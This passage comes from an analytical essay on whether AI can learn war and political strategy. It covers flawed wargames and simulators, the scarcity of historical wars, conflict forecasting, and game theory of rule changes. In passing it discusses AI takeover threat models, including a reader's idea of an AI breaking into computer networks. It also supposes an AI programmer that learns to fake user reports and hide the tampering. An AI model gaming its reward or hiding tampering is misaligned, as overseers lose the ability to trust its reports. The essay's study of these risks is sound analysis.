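The political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks the forecasters misunderstood how skill and technology combine. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), he first argues that neither bombing alone nor better American tanks can explain the low losses. At least 600 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing and fought back, more than the whole Israeli army had in 1967. US Marines with tanks from the 1960s had fewer losses than the Army. And in training battles in California, American units with the newest tanks usually lost to a skilled opponent who simulated the Soviet tanks that Iraq used.

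Biddle thinks advanced weapons made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging than they would have been in earlier wars. On 26 February 1991, three troops of American cavalry met an elite Iraqi brigade in a sandstorm, at a map line called 73 Easting. The Iraqis had piled loose sand around their tanks, which made the tanks easy to find and didn't stop modern shells. Their outposts also failed to warn of the attack. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

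Researchers had recorded this battle in enough detail to refight it in a combat simulation. Biddle used their results to see what would happen if the Iraqis corrected their mistakes, or if the Americans lost some of their advantages.

| Simulated conditions | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As in the real battle | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but don't dig in properly | about 2 |
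| Iraqis dig in properly and get a warning | almost 50 |
| Americans lack thermal sights, Iraqis make both mistakes | 16 |
| Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air, Iraqis make both mistakes | 40 |
| Americans arrive strung out, Iraqis make both mistakes | more than 25 |

Correcting either Iraqi mistake alone led to the loss of at most three more American vehicles, but correcting both led to the loss of nearly 50. A model that adds up separate effects for numbers, weapons and training would not capture this interaction. A forecaster would also have needed to know how well the Iraqis would dig in and keep watch, which is hard to learn before a war.

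Biddle uses a combat simulation to explain why other forecasts failed, so his argument can't be stronger than that simulation. He admits that simulation is not reality and also draws on the history of the battle. Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, argues instead that the Iraqi army was far smaller and weaker than people thought. Both accounts imply that counting weapons was a poor way to forecast this war.

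### Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026

Three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours and that 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers could be killed. Kyiv didn't fall, and the Russians withdrew from the area around it within six weeks of invading. The war was still going on in the summer of 2026. The public reports didn't describe any model or wargame behind the estimate, so this was a failure of expert expectations that can't be traced to a particular simulation.

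Instructors at the US Marine Corps University wrote in March 2022 that a wargame they had run shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine closely resembled the invasion's opening days. They published this after the invasion had begun, and they might not have published a game that had predicted the war poorly.

Games about Iran are harder to score. In March 2012 the New York Times described an American military game that began with an Israeli strike on Iran's nuclear sites. In the game, Iranian missiles then killed about 200 Americans aboard a Navy ship, the United States joined the war, and the fighting spread across the region. In the real war, the United States and Israel attacked together on 28 February 2026. Iran struck American bases and Gulf states, and most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. The game correctly predicted a regional war, but not how the United States would enter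 it, and American deaths in the first weeks were far below 200. Many people who had never played a wargame also expected a regional war, so this success is weak evidence that wargames predict well.

The Atlantic staged a wargame about Iran in 2004. Sam Gardiner, the retired colonel who ran it, concluded that Iran's nuclear programme had no military solution. That conclusion is too broad for one campaign to confirm or refute.

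### When referees overrule the result

In May 1942 Japanese naval officers rehearsed their coming attack on Midway, an American base in the Pacific. An umpire rolled dice for an American air attack and got nine hits, enough to sink the aircraft carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was in charge of the rehearsal, reduced the nine hits to three. This saved *Akagi*, and *Kaga* later returned to the game for the next operation. A month later the Japanese lost both ships in the real battle, along with two other carriers.

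Ugaki may have been right to change the dice result, though people often tell this story as a warning that the Japanese ignored. The attackers in the game were land-based bombers, which hit no Japanese carriers in the real battle. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage.

In Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise that cost about $250 million, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded an imaginary enemy in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle to avoid interception, then attacked with missiles and small boats. In the simulation, he sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. They later ordered Van Riper to leave some of his air defences exposed and stopped him from using certain tactics, and he gave up his command in protest.

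The organisers had a reasonable argument for refloating the ships, since thousands of troops waiting to take part would otherwise have had nothing to do. The later restrictions are harder to defend, because they gave the American side an easier opponent in an exercise meant to test its new methods.

Something similar happened in Germany in April and May 2026, when an American armoured brigade of 3,500 soldiers faced an opposing force that included Ukrainian drone operators. TechRadar's *US get harsh wake up call* reports that the drones knocked out vehicles so quickly that the organisers put them back into play as new units. Nobody fired live ammunition. Observers usually counted a vehicle as destroyed if a drone hovered over it for long enough, though in combat some of those drones might have been jammed or failed to explode. Over two weeks, the Americans got better at hiding, spreading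 out and jamming the drones. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone regiment 'decimates' 3,500-strong U.S. armored brigade combat team* notes that organisers design these exercises to defeat the visiting unit so that it learns.

Putting the lost vehicles back gave the soldiers more practice, and they still knew about the losses. But it becomes a problem when someone uses the final result to predict a war.

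### Successes, and how to count them

The best-known success is the US Naval War College, which between the world wars played more than a hundred games of a war with Japan. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the war, later said that nothing in it had come as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. The games also showed that rushing across the ocean to the Philippines would bring heavy losses, and planners moved toward a slower advance from island to island. But many players expected a great battle between battleships, and they underestimated Japanese torpedoes. Because the college played so many games, some were bound to resemble the war.

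The Dupuy Institute has since tested Dupuy's model more systematically, on battalion-sized battles from the First World War, the Second World War and later conflicts. For the first run of each battle, the researchers assumed that the two sides were equally effective in combat. They used the result to calculate what the difference in effectiveness should have been, then ran the battle again with that difference. The first run fairly tests whether the model can predict the winner from numbers and circumstances. The second is a much easier test because an important input comes from the battle the model is meant to reproduce.

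The institute also says it has correctly predicted casualty rates in the Gulf War, the 1995 intervention in Bosnia and the Iraq insurgency. Yet its own review found that American losses in the Gulf fell below Dupuy's margin of error. Whether his forecast was a success depends on whether it is compared with the actual losses or with other forecasts. Mearsheimer came closest on deaths, but "under 1,000" covers a wide range, and with so many forecasters, somebody was likely to do well.

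Lists of failures can mislead in the same way. Biddle (2006), in *Military Power*, recalls that Europeans expected a short war in 1914, that the speed of France's defeat in 1940 surprised even the Germans, and that the losses of the 1973 Arab–Israeli war stunned both sides. People remember these wars partly because they were surprising. But Biddle also gives more systematic evidence that standard measures of military power predict who wins about as well as a coin flip. A fair test of wargames would need a complete list of forecasts, made before the wars and specific enough to score. Nobody has such a list, and armed forces keep many of their games secret.

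### The base of sand, and Perla's defence

Before the Gulf War showed how wrong combat simulations could be, two experienced military modellers, Davis and Blumenthal, argued in *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991) that the Pentagon was spending heavily on computers and graphics while neglecting the accuracy of its models. They drafted the paper in March 1990 and finished it before the ground war began.

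Critics complained that simulations calculated losses in great detail but hid tactics, strategy and command in fixed assumptions. Some organisations accepted a new model if it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster. When NATO asked in 1989 for the minimum number of divisions it needed to hold its front, analysts' answers ranged from 15 to 45. Officers also learned false lessons from wargames. Some maps divided the land into large hexagons with average terrain, which made passable regions look impenetrable. Many games also taught that an attack fails without a big advantage in numbers, because the models gave too little weight to surprise and speed.

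Davis and Blumenthal wanted more research on real battles, and thought people should use models to explore possibilities instead of treating them as "answer machines". They pointed out that the raw ratio of forces has historically had no relation to who won, but that results make sense once a model accounts for terrain, preparation and skill. However, analysts often learn the values of these factors only after the battle.

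Peter Perla, a naval analyst who wrote *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), defended wargames by arguing that they aren't meant to predict. In his view, a game lets people practise making decisions against a thinking opponent and shows them problems they hadn't considered. By this standard, the Midway game was useful when the dice sank *Akagi*, whether or not nine hits were likely. It gave the officers a reason to ask what they would do if American planes caught their carriers, but they failed to take the question seriously enough.

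Perla's defence works well for human players, who can learn from a game without believing its result. It doesn't help someone who wants to train an AI by self-play, because the program learns from the result of every game, whether or not that result is realistic.

### What an AI would learn from these simulators

The American military is already bringing AI into its wargames. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists a Naval War College conference on the subject and a tournament between service members and AI, both from October. But games with human players are far too slow for self-play, since the college took two decades to play its interwar games. An AI would need a combat simulation that runs without human players, and it would learn that simulation's errors too.

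Suppose the simulation uses the square law but real fighting follows the linear law. In the earlier example, the AI would learn to attack 500 better soldiers with 1,000 worse ones, because this wins every simulated battle. It would lose its whole force in a real battle, and more training in the same simulation would only reinforce the mistake.

If the map wrongly showed a region as impenetrable, the AI would leave it unguarded, just as the noughts and crosses program never learned about diagonals. If destroyed vehicles came back, as they did in Germany, the AI would learn to waste them unless the score counted each loss. If the referees protected one side, as they did in Millennium Challenge, the AI playing that side would never learn to defend against the forbidden tactics. The AI would also tend to exploit such errors, as it would with errors in a learned world model.

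Designers could reduce the danger by training the AI in many simulations that use different laws of attrition, levels of skill and numbers of troops. It would then favour plans that work under most of these assumptions, and might be more cautious about attacking with 1,000 soldiers. This helps with facts the designers know are uncertain, but not with possibilities every simulation leaves out. An AI trained only in models like Epstein's would never have met an army that surrendered with little resistance, as Iraq's conscripts did in 1991.

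## Are there enough wars and political contests to learn from?

An AI that learned from real wars instead of combat simulations would avoid the simulations' errors but would have very few wars to learn from. The standard list comes from the Correlates of War project, which counts an interstate war when the armed forces of two or more states fight and at least 1,000 combatants die. The list contains 95 such wars between 1816 and 2007 (Stam, Reiter and Horowitz, 2014, *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*). The project keeps a separate list of wars that take place mainly inside one state (Correlates of War, *COW War Data, 1816–2007*).

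Other researchers count smaller or less violent contests, such as militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne keep a list of coup attempts, Matthew Kroenig has counted crises between nuclear-armed states, and the NELDA project records national elections.

| Kind of episode | Period | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
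| Interstate wars | 1816–2007 | 95 |
| Civil wars | 1816–2007 | more than 300 |
| Militarised disputes between states | since 1816 | more than 2,000 |
| Coup attempts | since 1950 | nearly 500 |
| Crises between nuclear-armed states | 1945–2001 | 20 |
| National elections | since 1945 | about 3,000 |

These categories overlap, because interstate wars usually count as militarised disputes too. Even with this double counting, the whole table has only as many cases as AlphaZero played games of chess in about five seconds. The Stratego program Ataraxos played 163 million games.

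### How many trials it takes

Suppose the usual strategy wins 50% of the time and a new one really wins 55%. Over n independent trials, the share of wins varies around the true rate, p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, so the observed share has to differ from 50% by at least 1.96 standard deviations. They also usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, so the true rate has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond that threshold. The gap of 0.05 must cover both distances:

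0.05 = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)] / √n

n = [(0.98 + 0.418) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

At the historical rate of 95 wars in 192 years, 780 wars would take nearly 1,600 years. The figure of 780 assumes researchers already know that the usual strategy wins 50% of the time. If they had to estimate both strategies' success rates, they would need about 1,565 trials of each.

Larger advantages are much easier to detect.

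| True success rate of the new strategy | Trials needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 47 |
| 80% | about 20 |
| 90% | about 10 |

If wars were independent trials, 95 of them could reveal a strategy that won 64% of the time, and 20 nuclear crises could reveal one that won 80%. An AI can therefore learn from history about big advantages, such as having far more soldiers or allies, but it can't learn much about which good strategies are slightly better than others.

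Much of the skill gained through self-play comes from small improvements. During AlphaGo Zero's training, a new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. Winning 55% of games corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, and the full AlphaGo Zero was 2,041 points stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Closing that gap 35 points at a time would take about 58 improvements, and testing them would take more than 23,000 games even if every attempt succeeded.

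Most strategies don't work, and scarce data also make it hard to distinguish the ones that do from the ones that were lucky. If analysts tested 200 worthless strategies against the same list of wars, they should expect about five to look significantly better than average by chance. A Go program can play another few hundred games to check whether a strategy was just lucky.

### Why a war is worth less than a trial

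Wars differ greatly, but the calculation treats them as repeated trials of the same event. Correlates of War counts both the Falklands War of 1982, which lasted ten weeks, and the Second World War. A strategy that suits an island campaign may be useless in a continental one, so researchers have to compare similar cases. Sorting 95 wars by three yes-or-no features, such as whether the attacker had allies, produces eight groups with an average of about 12 wars each.

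Wars also influence one another. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*, published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, notes that conflicts tend to recur and to cluster in space. Six of the 95 wars involved Israel, and the participants remembered the earlier ones. After Israeli aircraft and tanks defeated Egypt in 1967, for example, Egypt prepared for the 1973 war by acquiring large numbers of missiles to use against both. If the results of n cases have a correlation of ρ with one another, they tell researchers about as much as

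n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, six wars are worth 1.7.

Nobody can see what would have happened if a government had chosen differently, and governments don't choose at random. Suppose strong states win 70% of their wars and weak states 30%, whatever strategy they use. If strong states attack early in 80% of their wars and weak states in 20%, and the two groups are equally common, early attackers win 62% of the time and everyone else 38%. Attacking early looks effective, though in this example it makes no difference. More wars of the same kind would only make the misleading estimate more precise. A program playing Go against itself can avoid this problem by trying different moves from the same position.

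Technology changes too. Fewer than 40 of the 95 wars began after 1945, and none involved swarms of cheap attack drones. A war against a superintelligence would involve a participant that no earlier war had.

Even the historical results are uncertain. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz applied the Correlates of War project's own criteria to its list of wars and found that more than 30% needed a correction to at least one basic fact: whether the war belonged on the list, who took part, who started it, or how it ended. If 10% of recorded results were wrong, a strategy that really won 55% of the time would appear to win 54%, and the number of trials needed would rise from about 780 to more than 1,200.

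### How well statistics predict conflict

Researchers have tried to get around the shortage of wars by predicting violence month by month. The best-known system, VIEWS, forecasts how many people will die in fighting that involves a government. It covers every country and, in Africa and the Middle East, also squares about 55 kilometres across.

An earlier VIEWS contest asked teams to predict changes in death tolls. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that that contest's best individual models were complex and used a lot of data, but most entries did worse than a forecast of no change. Even sophisticated models tended to miss new conflicts in previously peaceful places, where a warning would have been most useful.

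Monthly data contain fewer independent examples of war than their size suggests. The years from 1990 to 2023 contain nearly 80,000 combinations of a country and a month, but 87% of these have no conflict deaths, and the rest come from a much smaller number of conflicts. A five-year war contributes 60 months that have most of their causes in common. A single war can also dominate the results. In the year to July 2025, Ukraine had 57,166 conflict deaths, more than three times as many as any other country, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025).

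For the next contest, 13 teams had to give probabilities for a range of death tolls. These are more useful than a single number, because a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths have the same average but call for different preparations. In February 2025, partway through the year the teams were forecasting, PRIO reported that a simple benchmark called Conflictology was leading in forecasts for countries and for smaller areas. Conflictology takes the death tolls from 12 recent months in a place and treats each one as equally likely to recur.

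Some newer models do better than such benchmarks. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) reports that a method using decision trees beat several forecasts based on conflict history up to a year ahead, although the overall differences were marginal. According to *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), the HydraNet model, which uses only the pattern of past violence in space and time, identified the places most at risk better than a 2020 version of VIEWS that also used political and geographical data. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tests forecasts over six months, on the judgement that current methods probably can't reliably predict changing conflicts a year ahead. It doesn't establish where the limit lies.

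These systems get much of their accuracy from the fact that places with recent fighting tend to have more of it. They don't reason about a particular leader's intentions, as human forecasters and language models can. Their task is also easier than a strategist's in one respect, because they can rely on what governments usually do, while a strategist needs to know what would happen after doing something unusual.

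### Barak and Edelman's argument

Barak and Edelman accept that AI may surpass people in many fields, but argue that its advantage will be much greater in short tasks than in long-term strategy. They therefore compare an AI that pursues long-term plans with people helped by powerful AIs built for short tasks. An AI could outperform today's humans but not people with that help. They argue that an AI could take control only if AIs with long-term goals were far more powerful than other AIs in several important areas.

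Their argument starts from how people grade work. Engineers can test software or a bridge design before anyone relies on it, but nobody can confidently assess a ten-year strategy for a company or a country until someone has carried it out. Even then the verdict may be unclear. They cite the continuing disagreement over Jack Welch, who ran General Electric for two decades.

Long-term strategy is hard to train when the reward comes only at the end. Suppose each step of a task has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. An AI's chance of reaching the reward is 60% for a task of ten steps, 8% for 50 and about one in 28,000 for 200. Most attempts at a long task would teach the AI very little. AlphaZero could learn despite having to wait for its reward because chess allows few moves each turn and a program can return to an earlier position to try another. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers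 to train powerful AIs mainly on short tasks with clear scores.

Barak and Edelman also argue that extra intelligence brings smaller returns as plans get longer. Detailed simulations of the atmosphere greatly improve weather forecasts for the next few days, but for a day several months away they do little better than the seasonal average. They think companies and countries behave similarly, because they involve many people who are hard to predict and who react to one another. On their view, even a brilliant forecaster can't beat a simple rule beyond some point. Conflictology's success is consistent with this view, but it beat only a dozen or so statistical models, so it can't show where that point lies for a much more capable AI.

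Barak and Edelman also cite data from Swedish army entrance tests, in which doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and members of parliament 0.7. They say that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

They conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. An AI adviser could recommend selling a product at a loss to increase the company's market share, and the board could check that reasoning. An AI chief executive might propose a move like a queen sacrifice in chess, justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. A sensible board would be reluctant to trust it, and unpredictable events would probably disrupt such an elaborate plan.

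### What their readers replied

Barak and Edelman also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, where several readers doubted that short and long tasks require such different skills. One commenter pointed out that language models train on a very short task, predicting the next word, yet learn a lot about how events unfold over years. On this view, most long-term planning consists of short steps of reasoning about the distant future. An AI could use tasks with quick feedback to learn to find flaws in arguments, estimate costs and anticipate objections, and then apply these skills to planning a war.

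This seems to me the strongest reply, because it doesn't require any more wars.

But quick feedback can't correct an AI's mistaken beliefs about slow processes, such as how long a population will tolerate an occupation.

Other readers questioned whether an AI would need superior long-term plans. One suggested that it could make simple, short plans in areas where it had an advantage, such as breaking into computer networks. A reader of Barak and Edelman's blog objected that it isn't enough to show that most elaborate strategies fail, because an AI needs only one long-term strategy that works much better than anything people have.

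Another commenter thought they had misapplied chaos theory. Small errors ruin long-range weather forecasts because the weather keeps returning to the same range of conditions, so the forecaster can do no better than predict the average. But wealth and technology can keep growing. A country that invests in better factories for 30 years may win a later war without having predicted any of its battles. Barak answered that the predictable part of such trends is usually simple, so people could exploit it too. His answer is plausible for a decision to build factories, but less so for choosing which of a hundred immature technologies to back.

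The evidence about Swedish leaders drew the most convincing criticism. Companies choose leaders for experience, charisma and connections as well as intelligence, which lowers the leaders' average test score even if intelligence helps at every level. Differences among people are also weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range. Edelman, commenting as benedelman, conceded that this might be the weakest part of the essay and that good evidence was very hard to find. He added that AIs built for short tasks might give human leaders whatever benefit extra intelligence would bring.

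Another reply is that a company might train an AI to consider the longer term without meaning to. Suppose the company scores an AI programmer by users' reports in the first hour after a release, and the AI learns to fake the reports. If the company discovers this a month later and trains the AI not to do it, the AI may become honest, or it may learn to avoid tricks that anyone would discover within a month. Edelman doubted that AIs would hide their tampering well enough for businesses to ignore the problem. This exchange is more about whether an AI would want to carry out long plans than about whether it would be good at them.

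### Learning more from each case

A win or a loss carries at most one bit of information, so the results of all 95 interstate wars would fit into 12 bytes. But the written records of a single war can fill a library. These orders, maps, diplomatic messages and memoirs describe thousands of smaller decisions whose results became clear within days, such as whether a convoy arrived or an ambush worked. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about two million tokens (words or parts of words) a year. At that rate, a person would need 500,000 years to get through the trillion tokens they expected future AIs to train on.

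Records can also provide some evidence about choices that leaders rejected. Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings during the Cuban missile crisis, so historians know what his advisers expected an air strike to achieve. Soviet sources have since revealed weapons that the Americans didn't know about. An AI that had studied both could judge the air strike better than Kennedy could, although nobody could check its answer.

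Ten thousand books about the First World War still describe only one outcome. They can teach an AI a great deal about supply, morale and negotiation, because each war provides many examples of these, but much less about which overall strategy wins. AlphaGo's value network had a similar problem when it trained on human games, and memorised the winners despite having many positions from each game. The books may also mislead an AI, since generals write memoirs partly to defend their decisions and governments keep embarrassing documents secret.

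### Learning from smaller contests

Smaller contests provide many more results, and some allow controlled experiments. Before a 2006 election in Michigan, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent letters to randomly chosen households, telling them which of their neighbours had voted in earlier elections and promising an updated list after this one. Turnout was 37.8% among people who received these letters and 29.7% among those who received nothing. There are few national elections, but each has enough voters for a campaign to test thousands of small decisions. This supports Barak and Edelman's view that AI will learn short tasks most easily, though a long campaign consists partly of such tasks.

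Militarised disputes between states resemble wars more closely, but most end without a clear winner. Business rivalry offers a vast number of cases involving bluffs, alliances and surprise. However, companies compete under laws that courts enforce, and they can't resort to military force when they lose.

A simple calculation shows how much such cases could be worth. Suppose an AI has studied so many business disputes that it knows exactly how often a certain kind of bluff succeeds in them. Suppose also that the success rate in military crises typically differs from the business rate by about 10 percentage points, measured as a standard deviation. The business data then tell the AI about as much as n military crises would, where

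√(0.25 / n) = 0.10, so n = 25

Another million business disputes wouldn't make the business data worth more than 25 crises, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the difference between business and war. That is still more than the number of nuclear crises in Kroenig's list. If the typical difference were only 5 points, the business data would be worth 100 crises, and if it were 20 points, only about six. Researchers would have to estimate that difference from military crises, which are scarce.

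## What happens when a player changes the rules?

Past cases help a strategist only if the next contest resembles them, and a player who expects to lose has a good reason to make it different. Lee Sedol couldn't do this against AlphaGo because he wasn't free to place two stones in one turn, demand a bigger board or bring in a partner.

"Changing the rules" can mean at least three things: making a move the other side hasn't foreseen, changing what the results are worth, or changing the contest itself. These cause different problems for a system that learned by practice.

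### Surprise, commitment and a cancelled market

In May 1940 the French high command expected the main German attack either at the fortified Maginot Line or further north, through Belgium. German tanks instead came through the Ardennes, the wooded hills in between, and crossed the river Meuse on the fourth day. France signed an armistice six weeks after the attack began. Attacking through the Ardennes broke no rule of warfare. General André-Gaston Prételat had even run a map exercise in 1938 in which the Germans used that route, but the high command left it out of its plans. Self-play could find such a move if the simulator's map let tanks through the forest.

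In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied moves that change payoffs. During the Cold War, the United States kept several thousand soldiers in West Berlin, deep inside East Germany. They couldn't have held the city against the Soviet army. Schelling argued that they were useful because they would die in an attack, and no American government could then have stayed out of the war.

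| Result | US payoff without troops there | US payoff with troops there | Soviet payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviets leave West Berlin alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soviets take it and the US accepts this | −5 | −25 | 5 |
| Soviets take it and the US fights | −20 | −20 | −20 |

Without troops in the city, the United States would rather lose it than fight, so the Soviet Union gains by taking it. Stationing troops there makes accepting the loss worse for the United States than fighting. The Soviet Union can work this out, so it leaves the city alone. The United States ends up with 0 instead of −5 because it made one of its own outcomes worse. A program that had practised the Soviet side under the payoffs without troops would still take the city once the troops were there, and start a war.

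In financial markets, an exchange can change the contest itself by cancelling trades after they are made. On 8 March 2022 the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange more than doubled within hours and passed $100,000 a tonne. The exchange stopped trading and cancelled that day's trades, worth about $12 billion. Someone who had predicted the price perfectly and sold at the top would have kept none of the profit. Two trading firms, Elliott and Jane Street, sued the exchange for about $470 million and lost, first in the High Court in 2023 and then on appeal in 2024.

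### Riker on restructuring a choice

The political scientist William Riker thought that politicians often win this way. In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), he distinguished persuading people from restructuring their choice, which he called *heresthetic*. Restructuring leaves people's preferences unchanged. A politician can add an option or an issue, change the order of the votes, or vote against their own preference in an early round to get a better final result.

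Suppose three ministers have to decide how to respond to a hostile neighbour.

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Negotiate | Blockade | Attack |
| Ben | Blockade | Attack | Negotiate |
| Clara | Attack | Negotiate | Blockade |

Clara ranks a blockade last because she thinks it would only give the enemy time to prepare. If the only options are negotiation and a blockade, Anna and Clara outvote Ben, and the government negotiates. That is Ben's worst result, so he proposes an attack as a third option. There is now a second vote between the winner of the first vote and an attack, and Ben and Clara choose the attack, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

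The order of the votes matters just as much because every option loses to one of the others. A majority prefers negotiation to a blockade, a blockade to an attack, and an attack to negotiation.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate or blockade | Negotiate | Negotiate or attack | Attack |
| Blockade or attack | Blockade | Blockade or negotiate | Negotiate |
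| Attack or negotiate | Attack | Attack or blockade | Blockade |

Whichever option enters last wins, so whoever sets the order decides the policy. But the others can respond. If Anna foresees that negotiation will lose to an attack, she can vote for the blockade in the first round. The blockade then wins that round and beats the attack, so she gets her second choice instead of her last. In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved much more generally that when people vote sincerely by majority on two or more issues at once, someone who controls the order of the votes can usually lead them from any starting point to any outcome.

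One of Riker's examples comes from the Roman Senate in AD 105. A consul had died, perhaps by suicide or at the hands of his servants, and the senators had to decide whether to acquit, banish or execute his freedmen. Pliny the Younger wanted an acquittal. His side was the largest of the three but not a majority, so it would have lost a simple vote on guilt. Pliny therefore got the Senate to vote on all three options at once. The leader of those who wanted executions then dropped his proposal and joined the supporters of banishment, who apparently won.

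Riker's best-known example of adding an issue is a question Abraham Lincoln asked his rival Stephen Douglas in an 1858 debate: could settlers keep slavery out of a territory? Saying no would have hurt Douglas in Illinois, and saying yes would anger Southern Democrats. Douglas said yes and kept his Senate seat, but his party split in 1860 and Lincoln became president with about 40% of the vote. The question may have mattered less than Riker thought, since Douglas had already given the same answer elsewhere. The political scientist Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that voting cycles like the ministers' are rare in practice.

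An AI that knew the ministers' preferences perfectly couldn't predict their decision without also knowing who would set the order of the votes. Once someone has listed the options, a computer can check every order immediately, but thinking of the new option is harder.

### The larger game

A game theorist can reply that each of these players made a move in a larger game rather than changing the rules. In the larger Berlin game, the United States first decides whether to station troops, and the Soviet Union then decides whether to attack. In the ministers' larger game, somebody first chooses the order of the votes. The London Metal Exchange's rules allowed it to cancel trades, so the traders had left one player out of their calculations. If every change of rules is a move in some larger game with fixed rules, a program like AlphaZero could learn that game by self-play.

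This reply is mathematically correct, but somebody would have to write down the larger game. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021) quotes the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who complained in 1972 that game theory removes surprise from war because it supposes that each player "knows everything that can happen".

Game theorists have since developed two ways to describe players who don't. One is the *hypergame*, which Peter Bennett introduced in the 1970s. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, define it as

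H = (N, {Gᵢ})

where N is the set of players and Gᵢ is the game as player i sees it, with its own list of players, actions and preferences. In their example, one player of rock paper scissors doesn't know that scissors exists. That player will reason that paper beats rock and never loses, and will always play paper. An opponent who knows about scissors can win every game.

Hypergames also have levels. A hypergame is at the first level if no player realises that the others see a different game, and at the second if at least one does. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) recounts Bennett's analysis of the German invasion of France in 1940, in which the French high command saw only two options, reinforcing the Maginot Line or reinforcing the north. The Germans saw the route through the Ardennes and knew what the French expected, so they attacked through the Ardennes and also attacked Belgium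 and the Netherlands to draw the best French troops north.

The other approach, *games with unawareness*, describes how players find out what they have missed. In Schipper's simplest example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an employee. The employee has three possible actions, but the manager knows about only two, both of which make delegation worthwhile. She delegates, and the employee takes the third action, which earns him 10 and leaves her with 0. Next time, she does the job herself. Schipper distinguishes this kind of discovery, which adds a possibility the player had never considered, from learning, which rules possibilities out.

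If no employee has used the third action yet, a program that learns the manager's role from past games can be wrong about the next one, however many games it has studied. Schipper proves that in any finite game, discoveries by rational players eventually stop. But the players may still understand the game differently by then, because they don't discover moves that nobody has a reason to use. A state may also never reach that point, because losing its first war to a surprise could leave it unable to fight another.

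Both theories can describe surprise only because the theorist knows the complete game. Bennett could include the Ardennes because he was writing decades after the tanks came through. A theorist in 1939 would have had to think of that route before including it. Trencsenyi and colleagues note that hypergames began as a method for analysing conflicts that were already over.

Players can also know that they're missing something. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, extend the theory to a player who knows that an opponent may have moves she can't conceive of. This knowledge can improve her decisions. Suppose a general has a 70% chance of winning if he commits all his troops and 65% if he keeps some in reserve. If the enemy does something unforeseen, his chances are 10% without the reserve and 50% with it. The reserve is worth keeping if the probability of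 a surprise, q, satisfies

0.65(1 − q) + 0.50q > 0.70(1 − q) + 0.10q

which means that q is more than 11%. The general doesn't need to know what the surprise would be, and past wars could give him a rough idea of how often surprises happen. On 16 May 1940 Winston Churchill asked the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, where his strategic reserve was. Gamelin answered that he had none.

An AI could learn from history to keep reserves, but it couldn't practise against moves that nobody had thought of. The larger game exists in theory, but nobody can simulate it because nobody can list its moves, and no simulator can work out what follows a move listed only as "something unforeseen". Self-play therefore can't train a system directly for such surprises. People can't list the moves either, so it remains an open question whether people or AI would handle them better.

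### How trained programs cope with new rules

OpenAI Five has more experience of changing rules than any other game-playing program. During the program's ten months of training, Dota 2's developer released three major updates that added items and abilities, and one of them also changed the map. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that retraining from scratch after every change would have cost too much, so they adapted the existing network, a process they called surgery.

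If an update gave the program new information, x′, alongside the old information, x, they connected it with weights of zero. For a layer of the network that had calculated y = Wx, this gives

y = Wx + 0 · x′

so the program played exactly as it had before. Training then raised the new weights if the information turned out to be useful. Where possible, Berner and colleagues phased in new features slowly, from none of the training games to all of them. They performed more than 20 of these operations, many of them for changes of their own, and switched to the latest version of Dota 2 eight days before beating the world champions.

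The adapted program was much weaker than one that Berner and colleagues later trained from scratch on the final version of the game. The new program took two months and about a fifth as much computation to train, and it beat the adapted one in more than 98% of games. The team had also improved its training settings by then, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from habits learned under the old rules. Each update to the game came as a working program, so OpenAI immediately had an exact simulator of the new rules, which a government would not have when an enemy changes the rules.

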